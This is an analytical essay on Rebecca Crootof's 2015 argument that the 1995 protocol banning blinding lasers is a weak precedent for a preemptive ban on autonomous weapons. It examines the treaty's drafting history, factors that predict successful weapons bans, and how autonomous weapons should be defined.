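# Rebecca Crootof's argument that the blinding laser ban is a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons

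## The 1995 ban on blinding lasers and the case for using it as a model

In October 1995, at a conference in Vienna, states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet used one in combat. *Precedent for Preemption*, a November 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, presented the ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets on their own, in advance. Two weeks later the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that the two kinds of weapon differ in the respects that decide whether a ban works. She listed twelve traits that favour a successful ban and found that only one, the engagement of civil society, clearly helped the case for banning autonomous weapons.

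Crootof also wanted new rules and backed the campaigners' call for a formal group of experts, but she disagreed with them about what to ask for. If the laser ban shows that governments will give up a new weapon on humanitarian grounds before trying it, campaigners have reason to hold out for a full ban. If the ban worked because of something peculiar to lasers, they could lose weaker rules that states would accept by holding out. A precedent helps in judging whether states would agree to a ban and whether it would hold, but it is weak evidence of whether a ban is desirable.

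### The convention and the text of Protocol IV

Both sides had the same forum in mind, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has a general framework and annexed protocols, each restricting one kind of weapon. The first three covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. States can add protocols as new weapons appear, which is how the laser ban became Protocol IV. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how this happened to autonomous weapons in November 2026, when Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in a conference's final report.

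Article 1 of Protocol IV forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. It also bars states from transferring such weapons to anyone. Article 2 requires states to take all feasible precautions against permanent blinding when they use other lasers, including by training their troops. Article 3 exempts blinding that is a side effect of legitimate military use. Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, seriously disabling loss of sight that leaves the victim with vision worse than 20/200, unable to see at 20 feet what a normally sighted person sees at 200.

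The history of these phrases comes mostly from Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the talks. Her *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) reports that the delegations disagreed on what "specifically" meant. The Americans took it to cover any weapon with blinding as one of its functions, the French took it to mean "exclusively", and the British would have preferred "primarily". The ICRC pressed the delegates to write the American reading into the article, and they did, so the ban covers a weapon even if blinding is only one of its functions.

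The phrase "unenhanced vision", by contrast, narrows the ban. The American delegation wanted it included to exempt lasers that attack optical equipment, which Article 3 mentions explicitly. That exemption makes sense for a laser that disables a camera, but it is harder to apply to one fired at binoculars, which blinds the person holding them and leaves the binoculars undamaged. Doswald-Beck argued that nobody could honestly call that blinding incidental, but the European Parliament complained of "loopholes" in November 1995.

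Protocol IV bans the use and transfer of blinding lasers but not their production, so a state could build them and keep them in a warehouse without breaking it. Ten states wanted to ban production too. Four objected that a production ban would need verification and that there was no time to negotiate any, and the chairman agreed that the inspections would have to be intrusive. The ban that Human Rights Watch proposed in 2015 went further. It would have covered the development of "fully autonomous weapons", the organisation's term for weapons that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and would have barred governments from contracting for them. On this point, the campaigners were asking states for something that the 1995 negotiators had considered and dropped.

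### How states came to agree

Sweden started the effort to ban blinding lasers. Its officials raised the matter at Red Cross meetings in the mid-1970s but found little support, according to *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014), a memo for CCW delegates by the disarmament group Mines Action Canada. When Sweden and Switzerland tried again at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction.

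The ICRC then began to watch the military press and, finding signs of real programmes, held four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991. At the first, the experts discussed whether anyone was likely to make the weapons on a large scale and whether existing law already forbade them. The second meeting covered the physics and medical aspects. The third compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban had argued that a soldier is better off blind than dead. At the fourth, six scientists and 37 officials from 22 countries discussed the law. They disagreed about whether blinding by laser was already illegal as a cause of superfluous injury, which is harm to combatants beyond what a military purpose requires, but the great majority favoured a new CCW protocol.

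In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the convention and tighten its rules on landmines. Sweden had to press persistently to leave room for any new protocol. In August 1994 it proposed to prohibit the use of laser beams against people with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging their eyesight. The ICRC proposed to ban blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, but several governments found this too broad. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol and only the United States opposed having one at all. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, in Laser Focus World, quotes the American delegate, Michael Matheson, as saying that the difficulties for legitimate battlefield lasers "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits to be gained".

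Doswald-Beck thought that two laser weapons helped the campaign that year, because ministries that had treated the subject as a distant prospect could no longer do so. At an arms fair in South-East Asia in the spring, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber", and its sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major use. The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a device mounted on an M16 rifle. Its stated purpose was to find and jam optical sights, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away.

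In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, some of them dormant. Fifty-one members of Congress wrote to Secretary of Defense William Perry in July, and the Pentagon reviewed its position. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations on a ban.

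Article 1 uses nearly the same wording. The American delegation proposed it in Vienna, and the other states mostly kept it. The treaty's definition of the banned weapon therefore follows what the United States, the treaty's main opponent, had already decided to give up. On 5 October 1995, during the talks, the Pentagon ordered the Army to end the Laser Countermeasure System. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998, after twenty states had ratified it.

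The American programme ended eight days before Protocol IV was adopted, but one of the five lessons in the Mines Action Canada memo is that preemptive bans "can work" because the conclusion of the protocol halted American and Chinese development. The prospect of a treaty surely contributed, since the Pentagon mentioned the talks in Vienna when it explained the decision. But the decision came out of a domestic review, under pressure from Congress and the press. In 1996 Doswald-Beck could report only "indications" that the Chinese company Norinco had withdrawn its laser.

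### The record since then

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, updated in March 2025, lists 128 parties to the convention and 111 to Protocol IV. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*, China joined the protocol in 1998, Russia in 1999 and the United States only in 2009. South Korea belongs to the convention but not to the protocol, and Iran and North Korea belong to neither.

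The two sides of the 2015 dispute largely agreed about compliance. Crootof called this by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon, and wrote that no signatory had ever violated it and that no state had ever used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch wrote that states had never produced or used the weapons. The claim that states never produced them is too strong, because the US Army had tested the Laser Countermeasure System, and Doswald-Beck mentions a "Laser Dazzle Sight" that the Royal Navy put on warships in the early 1980s and later gave up. It is safer to say that the weapons were never used in combat. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) still counts the ban among the most effective efforts in humanitarian disarmament.

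Still, nobody is responsible for checking that states comply with Protocol IV, which provides for no inspections. An Austrian proposal to require states to consult each other about problems lapsed in 1995 for lack of time. At a 2022 webinar held by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch suggested that states had hardly discussed how the protocol was working because they feared reopening it.

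Governments have complained of lasers pointed at their pilots and sailors. In May 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers near China's base in Djibouti had left two American airmen with minor eye injuries, which China denied. In February 2023 the Philippine Coast Guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding some of its crew. Neither complaint establishes a breach of Protocol IV, which bans lasers designed to blind permanently but allows those that only dazzle. The Americans and Filipinos described minor or temporary effects. Both incidents also took place outside armed conflict. Germany, Britain and several other states have declared that they will observe the protocol in peacetime too, but China has not.

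Doswald-Beck pointed out that any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one, so the line between dazzling and blinding is not firm. A state could call a device a dazzler even though it works as a blinding weapon at close range, and any case against the state would depend on what the device's designers intended.

Militaries have continued to develop other laser weapons. South Korea began to deploy a 20-kilowatt anti-drone laser in December 2024, and Britain and Israel have tested others. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, reviewed the legal questions in the Lieber Institute's *The Drone Threat, the Laser Response, and the Law* (2025) and thought it most unlikely that anyone had designed such weapons to blind. They burn through airframes and are usually aimed well above anyone's eyes. Campaigners can cite this as proof that a ban on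 one use of a technology leaves other uses alone, but it is equally good evidence that the ban required states to give up very little.

### The five parallels

Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic released their 18-page report on 9 November 2015. The clinic's accompanying press release, *Ramp Up Action to Ban Killer Robots* (2015), urged governments to move from informal to formal talks. The report called for at least three weeks of expert work in 2016, followed by a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one or two years. It drew on the ICRC's four expert meetings, the papers that Sweden and the ICRC wrote for the preparatory talks, summary records of governments' statements at the 1995 conference, and regional documents such as European Parliament resolutions. From these sources, the report identified five concerns that critics had raised about blinding lasers and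 were now raising about autonomous weapons: the Martens Clause, threats to civilians, proliferation, the need for legal clarity, and the protection of legitimate technology.

The evidence is strongest on proliferation. The ICRC told the 1995 conference that a blinding laser would "cost no more than an ordinary rifle". Experts at its 1991 meeting had estimated that rich countries would keep the weapon to themselves for at most 20 or 30 years, so even the strongest armies had a selfish reason to want nobody to have it. The Pentagon gave the same reason when it cancelled its own laser, citing a chance to stop the spread of "a new and dangerous weapon". For autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch relied on a July 2015 open letter in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers predicted that the weapons would be cheap to make and become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

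The evidence on legitimate technology is nearly as good. The United States said in Vienna that it would join the consensus so long as the protocol did not restrict lasers for targeting, range-finding or countering optical devices. Matheson said at the UNODA webinar that the narrow scope had helped to win over reluctant states. Human Rights Watch inferred that a ban on fully autonomous weapons could likewise spare self-driving cars and remotely piloted drones. That is possible in principle, but armies may want the autonomous weapons themselves, whereas the laser negotiators were separating a weapon that armies could do without from range-finders that they used every day.

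Legal clarity was also a concern. Sweden believed that existing law already forbade blinding lasers but still wanted a treaty because, as it wrote in 1994, "a general principle does not suffice" for a definite verdict on a new weapon. India took much the same view, while Argentina wanted a protocol because it saw no existing law on the subject. Governments could therefore support a new treaty without agreeing on what existing law covered. For autonomous weapons, the corresponding doubt is whether a machine could obey the rules of distinction (attack only military targets) and proportionality (do not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain).

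The Martens Clause, which goes back to the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, provides that where no treaty covers a case, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether these standards can make a weapon unlawful on their own or only guide the interpretation of existing rules. Human Rights Watch argued that on either reading the clause counts against a machine that decides to kill without compassion or human control, and that it had earlier counted against blinding lasers. Its clearest evidence from before the ban is Doswald-Beck's argument at the 1991 expert meeting that policy on new weapons should take particular account of the clause.

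In a resolution of 16 November 1995, the European Parliament used stronger language, declaring that deliberate blinding contravened the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Human Rights Watch dated this to June, before the negotiations, but Doswald-Beck's November date must be right, because the resolution welcomes the agreement, adopted a month earlier. The declaration therefore cannot have influenced anyone at the Vienna conference. The harshest descriptions at the conference, such as "abhorrent to the conscience of humanity", came from UN agencies and charities, while governments were milder. Chile came fairly close, hoping that the conference would help to prevent "inhumane technologies". These statements show revulsion at blinding weapons, but it is harder to show that the Martens clause itself persuaded a reluctant government.

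Of the five parallels, the threat to civilians has the weakest historical support. Switzerland told the conference that humanitarian motives should prevail over military ones, adding that "Nobody had ever lost a war by remaining human". But the conference was mainly about landmines, and several of the statements that Human Rights Watch quoted, such as Denmark's wish for "much-needed effective protection of civilian populations", would fit landmines at least as well. According to Doswald-Beck, officials readily accepted limits for the sake of civilians, but lasers are not indiscriminate, so the ICRC had to persuade them that there are also limits to what one may do to enemy soldiers.

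### The differences, and what the record leaves open

Near the end of its report, Human Rights Watch acknowledged several differences between the two weapons. Blinding lasers were objectionable because of the injury they cause, and autonomous weapons because of how they would decide to kill. The main legal objection to the lasers was superfluous injury, while the main objection to autonomous weapons was that they would have trouble telling soldiers from civilians. Blinding lasers are one type of weapon, while fully autonomous weapons are a broad class. The lasers also "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare", whereas some people had called autonomous weapons the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms.

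The report concluded from that last difference that a ban was all the more pressing, because a revolutionary weapon could set off an arms race, upset the balance of power and harm far more people than a blinding laser would. This is a reasonable argument that a ban is desirable, but it does not show that states would agree to one. It may well suggest the opposite, because governments will be slow to renounce a weapon that could transform war. Crootof objected at the time that the report noted the differences without addressing how they would affect states' willingness to give the weapons up.

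The report's sources could not have settled that question. A negotiating record can show which reasons governments gave and which wording they refused. This one shows that countries as different as Sweden, China and the United States were willing to cite humanitarian reasons and fear of proliferation in public, but it is weaker evidence of what they thought in private. Doswald-Beck noted in 1996 that no comprehensive official record of the drafting existed, and she relied partly on her own memory. The final wording of Article 2, the most disputed in the protocol, was settled in informal talks on the evening of 3 October, and she could not say how the delegates had reached it.

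The United States made some sacrifice in accepting the ban, giving up a weapon it had developed, tested and was about to buy. Mines Action Canada told delegates that the negotiators of the 1990s had put military considerations aside, but the drafting history does not support this. Britain warned that the early draft of Article 2 would force it to restrict ordinary lasers and so make its other weapons less accurate. The drafters changed the text, as they did wherever the ban affected something armies relied on. No government in Vienna had to choose between its humanitarian reasons and a weapon it thought it could not fight without. Evidence of how states behave when they do face that choice has to come from other weapons, including those that states tried to ban but kept using.

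## Crootof's comparison of past weapons bans

Crootof had already compared past weapons bans in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), a law review article published about five months before her reply to Human Rights Watch. She chose nine weapons that people often cited in the debate over autonomous weapons, including blinding lasers, and summarised in an appendix how states had banned or tried to ban each one. She then looked for traits that the successful bans shared and the failures lacked. She counted a ban as successful if states enacted it and it then limited the weapon's use.

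### Nine bans and eight traits

Four of the nine attempted bans failed. Pope Urban II forbade crossbows in wars between Christians in 1096, after they made it possible for a peasant with little training to kill a knight, but the weapon was too useful and the ban failed almost immediately. In 1899 states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, or "by other new methods of a similar nature", for five years. Twenty-four ratified that declaration, but France, Italy, Japan, Spain and Russia did not ratify the 1907 renewal, which came after the Wright brothers had flown. Britain tried more than once to outlaw submarines and failed. The naval powers did agree in the 1930s that a submarine must bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, but submarines had no room for the crew, and in the Second World War every state with submarines except Japan broke the rule. By 2015 states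 had agreed to limit the spread and testing of nuclear weapons but had not banned them.

Crootof listed the other five under the heading "Un/Successful Bans", roughly from the least to the most obviously effective: cluster munitions, anti-personnel landmines, biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. She was unsure whether to measure success by the number of parties to a treaty, by whether the main producers had joined, or by how often anyone had used the weapon since. She thought it too early to judge the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which China, Russia and the United States had not joined, and she called the success of the biological weapons treaty debatable.

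Crootof identified eight traits in past weapons bans that seem to make a ban more likely to succeed. It helps if the weapon causes superfluous injury, is inherently indiscriminate, or is ineffective, or if armies can achieve the same military end by other means. It also helps if the ban is clear and narrow, if states have already regulated the weapon or a similar one, if the public is concerned and civil society is active, and if enough states are committed.

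Crootof treated military value as far more important than whether a weapon causes superfluous injury or is indiscriminate. Campaigners have said that nearly every weapon causes superfluous injury, and she concluded that the claim does not significantly raise a ban's chances, except by stirring up the public. Near-universal agreement that nuclear weapons are indiscriminate had not produced a ban either. Most of the failed bans concerned weapons that were extremely effective and did what nothing else at the time could do. She quoted M. W. Royse, who wrote in 1928 that the Hague conferences had restricted weapons more or less in inverse proportion to their effectiveness, banning expanding bullets and "perfectly useless free balloons" but not high explosive shells. She thought later practice had borne this out "to some degree".

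### Watts's factors and the combined list

Sean Watts, a law professor at Creighton University and a US Army reserve lawyer, reached similar conclusions from a longer list of weapons that also included poison, firearms, incendiaries and flechettes. His *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015) names six factors that affect whether states will accept limits on a weapon: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military medics can treat the wounds it causes, how far it disrupts the social or military order, and its notoriety.

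In her reply to Human Rights Watch, Crootof credited Watts with seven factors and merged them with her own eight into a list of twelve. Watts's published article has only six factors, followed by a seventh heading, "Equivocations", for his caveats. The list still comes to twelve because three of the six roughly match traits Crootof already had, and the other three, novelty, deployment and disruptiveness, bring her eight to eleven. The twelfth, that others can identify violations, was part of the clarity trait in her June article.

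She gave her verdicts in running prose and did not go through the list item by item. Set against the twelve factors, they come out like this:

| Factor that favours a successful ban | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapon systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weapon is ineffective | Not met: they may be effective, though not uniquely so | Against: uniquely effective in some situations |
| Other means can achieve a similar military objective | For: dazzlers often can | Against: nothing else serves where a person could not survive or react in time |
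| The weapon is not novel and its effects are well understood | For: uses and effects were understood, predictable and limited | Against: no other weapon can act so independently |
| States have regulated it or similar weapons before | No verdict | Against: no related regulation |
| It is unlikely to cause social or military disruption | No verdict of her own | Against: significant potential for disruption |
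| Armed forces have not yet integrated it | For: nobody had used them in combat | Against: in development and in use |
| It causes superfluous injury, given prevailing medical care | For: likely, since dazzlers are available | Inconclusive: they need not cause it |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | No verdict | Inconclusive: armies can use them discriminately |
| It is notorious enough to spur civil society | For: they galvanised the public | For: an active campaign |
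| States are sufficiently committed | No verdict | Against: most states that develop or use them are uninterested or opposed |
| The ban is clear and narrow | For: it covers only lasers designed to blind | Against: no agreement on what it would cover |
| Others can identify violations | No verdict | Against: outsiders cannot see how autonomous a system is |

The last column has the single favourable factor that Crootof reported, but the column for lasers has more gaps than her summary suggests. She wrote that the laser ban succeeded "precisely because so many of these traits weigh in its favor", but she judged six of the twelve favourable and gave no verdict on five. For example, she did not explain how anyone would detect a breach of Protocol IV, though she counted the same difficulty against a ban on autonomous weapons. Her evidence for that difficulty with autonomous weapons was the SGR-A1,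 a South Korean sentry gun about which outside observers had published conflicting reports.

Novelty is also a problem, because the combined list differs somewhat from Watts's account. In the list, a weapon is easier to ban if it is not novel. Watts reported that armies readily accept weapons that developed from familiar ones, as the missile did from the catapult shot, and tend to suppress weapons that did not. He called the overall record mixed. States had been surprisingly willing to restrain aerial bombardment and chemical and biological weapons early on, but had resisted early limits on nuclear weapons, submarines and blinding lasers. On this evidence, the novelty of autonomous weapons could make a ban easier or harder.

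Watts applied his own factors to the subject a year later, in *Autonomous weapons* (2016). He found that some traits of the weapons favored regulation and others worked against it, and concluded that states were unlikely to agree soon to specific rules that would win meaningful ratification. Crootof reached a similar conclusion, but her main reason was that the weapons had already proved uniquely effective, whereas his was uncertainty about how effective they are. If both are right about how states think, a weapon's effectiveness makes a ban more likely only when everyone already knows that the weapon is of little use.

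### Why military value decides the case

The argument about precedent first appears in footnote 218 of the June article. Crootof wrote that Protocol IV has "little precedential value" for a ban on autonomous weapons because states can still achieve similar military objectives with other lasers, including those that blind temporarily. She cited earlier writers for the point and the Mines Action Canada memo for the opposite view. She added that the effects of blinding lasers were fairly predictable, unlike those of autonomous weapons that nobody has developed yet.

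In her article, Crootof gave blinding lasers as an example of a weapon that can efficiently disable enemy troops, and in her reply she granted that they "may be effective". She denied only that they were uniquely effective, because dazzlers can often do the same job. She cited American troops in Iraq, who in 2006 used dazzlers on drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints.

Crootof's dazzler example is weaker than her argument, which does not depend on it. Stopping a car is a different task from putting a soldier out of a battle, and what happened in 2006 cannot show what negotiators were relying on in 1995. An army that gives up blinding lasers still has many other ways to disable soldiers, such as rifles and artillery. But a state that gives up a defence able to react faster than any person may have no substitute.

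Crootof called it "morally bizarre" that Protocol IV lets an army burn a soldier to death with a laser but not blind him with one, though she thought her factors could explain the distinction. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer, objected to the distinction itself in Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* He argued that the ICRC's case for the ban undervalued the lives of blind people and ignored progress in treating blindness. In a second post, *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, he concluded that bans are based on a "snapshot in time" of a technology and that the law should regulate weapons' effects instead.

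### How far nine cases can support a prediction

Crootof warns in footnote 190 that the list of traits is not exhaustive and does not weigh the factors against one another. A score of one in twelve therefore means less than it seems to, especially as the factors overlap. Crootof inferred both the lack of earlier rules and the potential for disruption from the novelty of autonomous weapons, and the phrase "uniquely effective" is enough to decide the first two rows of the table. So five of the nine unfavourable verdicts rest on two observations. A sixth, on detecting violations, depends partly on a seventh, that the ban's scope is unclear.

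Crootof called state commitment the best indicator of a ban's success, since without it "no ban can be concluded". She noted that only a few of the more than eighty states at a May 2014 meeting of experts had called for a ban on autonomous weapons. But unlike the other factors, state commitment is most of what enacting a ban consists of, so using it to predict a ban's success is close to predicting an outcome from itself. The same indicator would have counted against the blinding laser ban in 1986, when most governments thought such lasers were science fiction. Crootof acknowledged that commitment can snowball as more states declare their support.

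Some of the other traits can be results of a ban as well as causes. Crootof herself says that many people credit the mine ban treaty with making landmines more shameful to use, and that military manuals now call biological weapons indiscriminate when they might simply have cited the treaty that bans them. If a ban helps create the traits that later seem to explain it, a list compiled afterwards will make successful bans look easier than they were, and will make a weapon that hasn't been banned yet look like a worse candidate for a ban.

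Nine cases are also very few for twelve factors, and the cases are not independent. The mine ban treaty inspired the one on cluster munitions, according to the demining charity MAG, and Crootof traced the chemical weapons ban to older rules against poison. Of her five more successful cases, only the laser ban came before anyone had used the weapon in war. She briefly mentioned one other early ban, the 1899 prohibition on projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, but both sides used chemical weapons extensively in the First World War. The legal scholar Eric Talbot Jensen also described other examples of such early restrictions as "extremely limited" in *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling* (2015).

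The balloon declaration is the closest to a further example, but it complicates one of Crootof's arguments. She thought states were unlikely to give up autonomous weapons while the possible uses were still far from understood. According to Jensen, delegates in 1899 rejected a permanent ban on bombing from balloons but accepted a five-year pause precisely because they did not know what the technology would be able to do. However, the restraint did not last once aircraft had proved useful, which supports Crootof.

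The hardest cases for the theory are the ones that Crootof conceded. She wrote that chemical weapons had proved useful in many situations, yet the ban on them was among the more effective in existence. Watts disagreed about the weapons, writing that they had never offered enough military advantage to count as effective. That two careful scholars classified them in opposite ways suggests that a weapon's effectiveness is hard to judge independently of what states later did, because it is tempting to decide that a weapon was not much use after armies have given it up.

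Landmines were her other possible exception. Armies worldwide were using them when states agreed to the ban in 1997, and the United States promised in 2014 to stop producing and acquiring the banned types, though it insisted that they had military value. Watts concluded from this that patient lobbying can make even an effective and widely deployed weapon open to regulation by making it notorious. If so, the one factor in favour of a ban on autonomous weapons may sometimes outweigh several against it, which simply counting the factors cannot show. Campaigners might then do better to cite landmines than lasers, although the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban treaty.

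### What has happened to the other bans since 2015

In 2015 Crootof wrote that a ban on nuclear weapons "still seems out of reach". Two years later, states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), the nuclear powers have not joined, but the treaty's members ended their first review conference on 4 December 2026 by agreeing to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing.

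Her forecast was therefore wrong about whether states could conclude a treaty. But she had also written that a ban would be hard to call successful if most of the world ratified it and the states with the weapon did not, and by that standard nuclear weapons still belong on her list of failed bans. The case shows the risk of using "successful" to mean both that a ban was enacted and that it had an effect. Governments without a weapon can write a treaty against it whenever enough of them want to, whatever its military value. Military value has more influence on whether governments that have the weapon sign the treaty and stay in it.

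The mine ban treaty has since tested the second of these. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have left it. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, and that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. In March 2025, Lithuania also became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

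Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and attributes part of the total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. But the figure is weak evidence about the withdrawals, since ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria.

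The departures support Crootof's main point. These governments had accepted a ban on a useful weapon, then withdrew when they began to fear they would need it. The two treaties that lost members are also the two she had ranked as least clearly effective. But only five of the 161 states she counted in the mine ban treaty have left, so the exception she conceded has shrunk but not disappeared. Protocol IV has meanwhile grown from the 104 parties she counted to 111, as one would expect of a ban on a weapon that armies do not miss.

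Crootof's verdict on autonomous weapons also depends on how they are defined, which the history of other weapons cannot settle. She counted them as effective and already integrated into armed forces because, on her definition, armies were using them in 2015. Human Rights Watch was asking for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which it said did not yet exist and so could not be described in either way. Crootof suggested that the definition might be the most critical determinant of a ban's success. States may well sign a ban if its threshold for autonomy is high enough to exclude weapons they already have, but they would then keep wide latitude to use weapons that select and engage targets on their own. She expected states to refuse if the threshold was low enough to include weapons they already have.

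## Whether autonomous weapons were already in use

Crootof drew her sharpest contrast with blinding lasers by arguing that autonomous weapons were already "in development and in use today". She and Human Rights Watch disagreed about which weapons to call autonomous, but hardly at all about what any particular gun or missile could do.

Most writers in 2015 agreed with the campaigners that autonomous weapons did not yet exist. In *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), John Lewis preferred regulation to a ban but accepted that nobody had fully developed such a weapon. Crootof acknowledged that she was contradicting a nearly universal consensus among supporters and opponents of a ban.

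### A definition based on capability

In her June article, Crootof defined an autonomous weapon system as one that is "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets", based on "conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints". She meant the definition for a treaty, so she wanted a yes-or-no test rather than the graded scales that engineers use, such as an eleven-level one at the US Air Force's research laboratory. She thought the legally important question was whether a person has to act before the weapon can use lethal force against a specific target.

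Crootof distinguished autonomous weapons from automated ones by whether they act on conclusions drawn from information. An ordinary landmine, which explodes when something presses on it, is automated. A mine would be autonomous if it processed the same signal to work out whether it came from a child or a tank. Crootof conceded that critics could fairly call this line arbitrary, since the second mine is much like the first with some computation added.

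Whether a weapon selects its target depends on how specific the human instruction is. If a crew picks one tank for a missile to home in on, the missile is semi-autonomous, but if they send it to find anything that looks like a tank, it is autonomous. Crootof compared this to the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that can either clean a dirty patch its owner picks or work its own way around the room.

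The most important words in Crootof's definition are "capable of". The Pentagon's 2012 directive had already defined autonomous weapons as those that "can" select and engage targets without further human intervention, including those that a person supervises. Later writers kept treating supervised weapons as a separate category, so Crootof made the wording more explicit. Under her definition, a weapon that could choose and attack targets alone is autonomous even if its crew never lets it do so, just as a Roomba is still an autonomous robot if its owner only uses it to clean single patches. She thought supervision should be covered by rules on how armies use a weapon.

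Crootof sorts weapons into four levels of autonomy. A pistol is inert, because it does nothing unless someone operates it. A traditional landmine is automated. A remotely operated drone is semi-autonomous, because it may have some autonomous functions but a person must still choose the specific target. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, is autonomous.

Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence system, is harder to classify. It recommends a response, and an operator has seconds to decide whether to fire. Crootof wrote that Iron Dome would be semi-autonomous if any human action were enough to make it so. But she thought approval at that speed was close to a rubber stamp, and that a weapon is effectively autonomous unless the operator has time to assess the target, its military significance and the likely incidental harm. Her diagram of the four levels therefore lists Iron Dome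 as autonomous.

Crootof's view of Iron Dome is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with the words "capable of" in her definition. She counts a weapon that could fire alone as autonomous even if its crew keeps control, so how people actually operate it doesn't matter. Yet she relies on how people operate a weapon when she counts it as autonomous because its crew has formal control but no time to think. Both rules widen the category, which makes it easier to find autonomous weapons already in service.

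### The weapons she counted

Crootof's best examples are ship defences. Aegis, an American naval combat system, has four modes. In "semiautomatic" mode, a person controls lethal force. In "casualty" mode, meant for when the crew is incapacitated, the system can fire in defence by itself. Crootof reported that 23 allied navies had some version of Aegis or the Phalanx, and that Russia, the Netherlands and Italy had similar guns. She also noted that Aegis may have played a part in the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner an American cruiser shot down in 1988. Six navies still used Aegis in 2015, which supports her view that states will not readily give up such weapons.

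Some missiles and mines also fit Crootof's definition well. Israel's Harpy flies over an area and attacks radars that match its programmed parameters, and whoever launches it does not know which radars it will hit. Israel has sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. The PMK-2, a sea mine that Russia and China use, releases a torpedo when a ship passes, and the people who laid it cannot know which ship that will be. She was less sure about Britain's Brimstone missile, which compares radar returns with a stored target signature, because she could not tell whether its operators programmed a specific target or a general type.

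Her evidence on land robots is weaker. South Korea had "allegedly" installed the SGR-A1 sentry gun along the demilitarized zone. The gun spots people, orders them to surrender and responds after consulting human supervisors. According to the trade press, it also has a mode that needs no human involvement. Guardium, an Israeli vehicle that patrols the Gaza border, can drive itself, but Crootof wrote only that it "may also be able to" select and engage targets. It was more likely to alert a command centre than to open fire, according to one of the reports she cited.

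Crootof listed the SGR-A1, Guardium and Aegis as weapons that armies were running in semi-autonomous or supervised modes. These weapons were therefore "in use" in the sense that armies had them in service, often without using their autonomy. Her footnotes also cite Werner Dahm, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, who wrote in 2012 that keeping people involved in decisions to attack was not then a military disadvantage. If he was right, autonomy was hard to replace in last-second defence but not yet in most other fighting.

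The contrast with lasers also depends on defining autonomous weapons by what they can do, while Protocol IV defines blinding lasers by what they are designed to do. If capability were the test for both, armies had already been using blinding lasers, such as range-finders, for years before the ban. Applying the design test to autonomous weapons would change less, because engineers built the Phalanx and the Harpy to attack without a person choosing each target. The contrast still holds, but it is weaker than Crootof claimed and fewer examples support it.

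### Why Human Rights Watch said they did not exist

In April 2015, Human Rights Watch called Iron Dome and the Phalanx "precursors" of fully autonomous weapons, Common Dreams (2015) reported. In November, the organisation said fully autonomous weapons were "years, not decades, away".

Human Rights Watch drew this distinction in its first report on the subject, in 2012, which classed weapons that can sense and attack targets with minimal human input as "automatic". The report cited the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who distinguished an automatic robot, which carries out a preprogrammed sequence in a structured environment, from an autonomous one, which adjusts to an open and unstructured environment. Crootof asked what could count as a structured environment in war, and objected that the same gun would change category when its owners moved it, which is a serious flaw in a treaty definition. Still,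 Sharkey's distinction reflects a difference in risk that hers leaves to later rules, since a gun firing at missiles over open sea is far less likely to kill a civilian than the same gun in a town.

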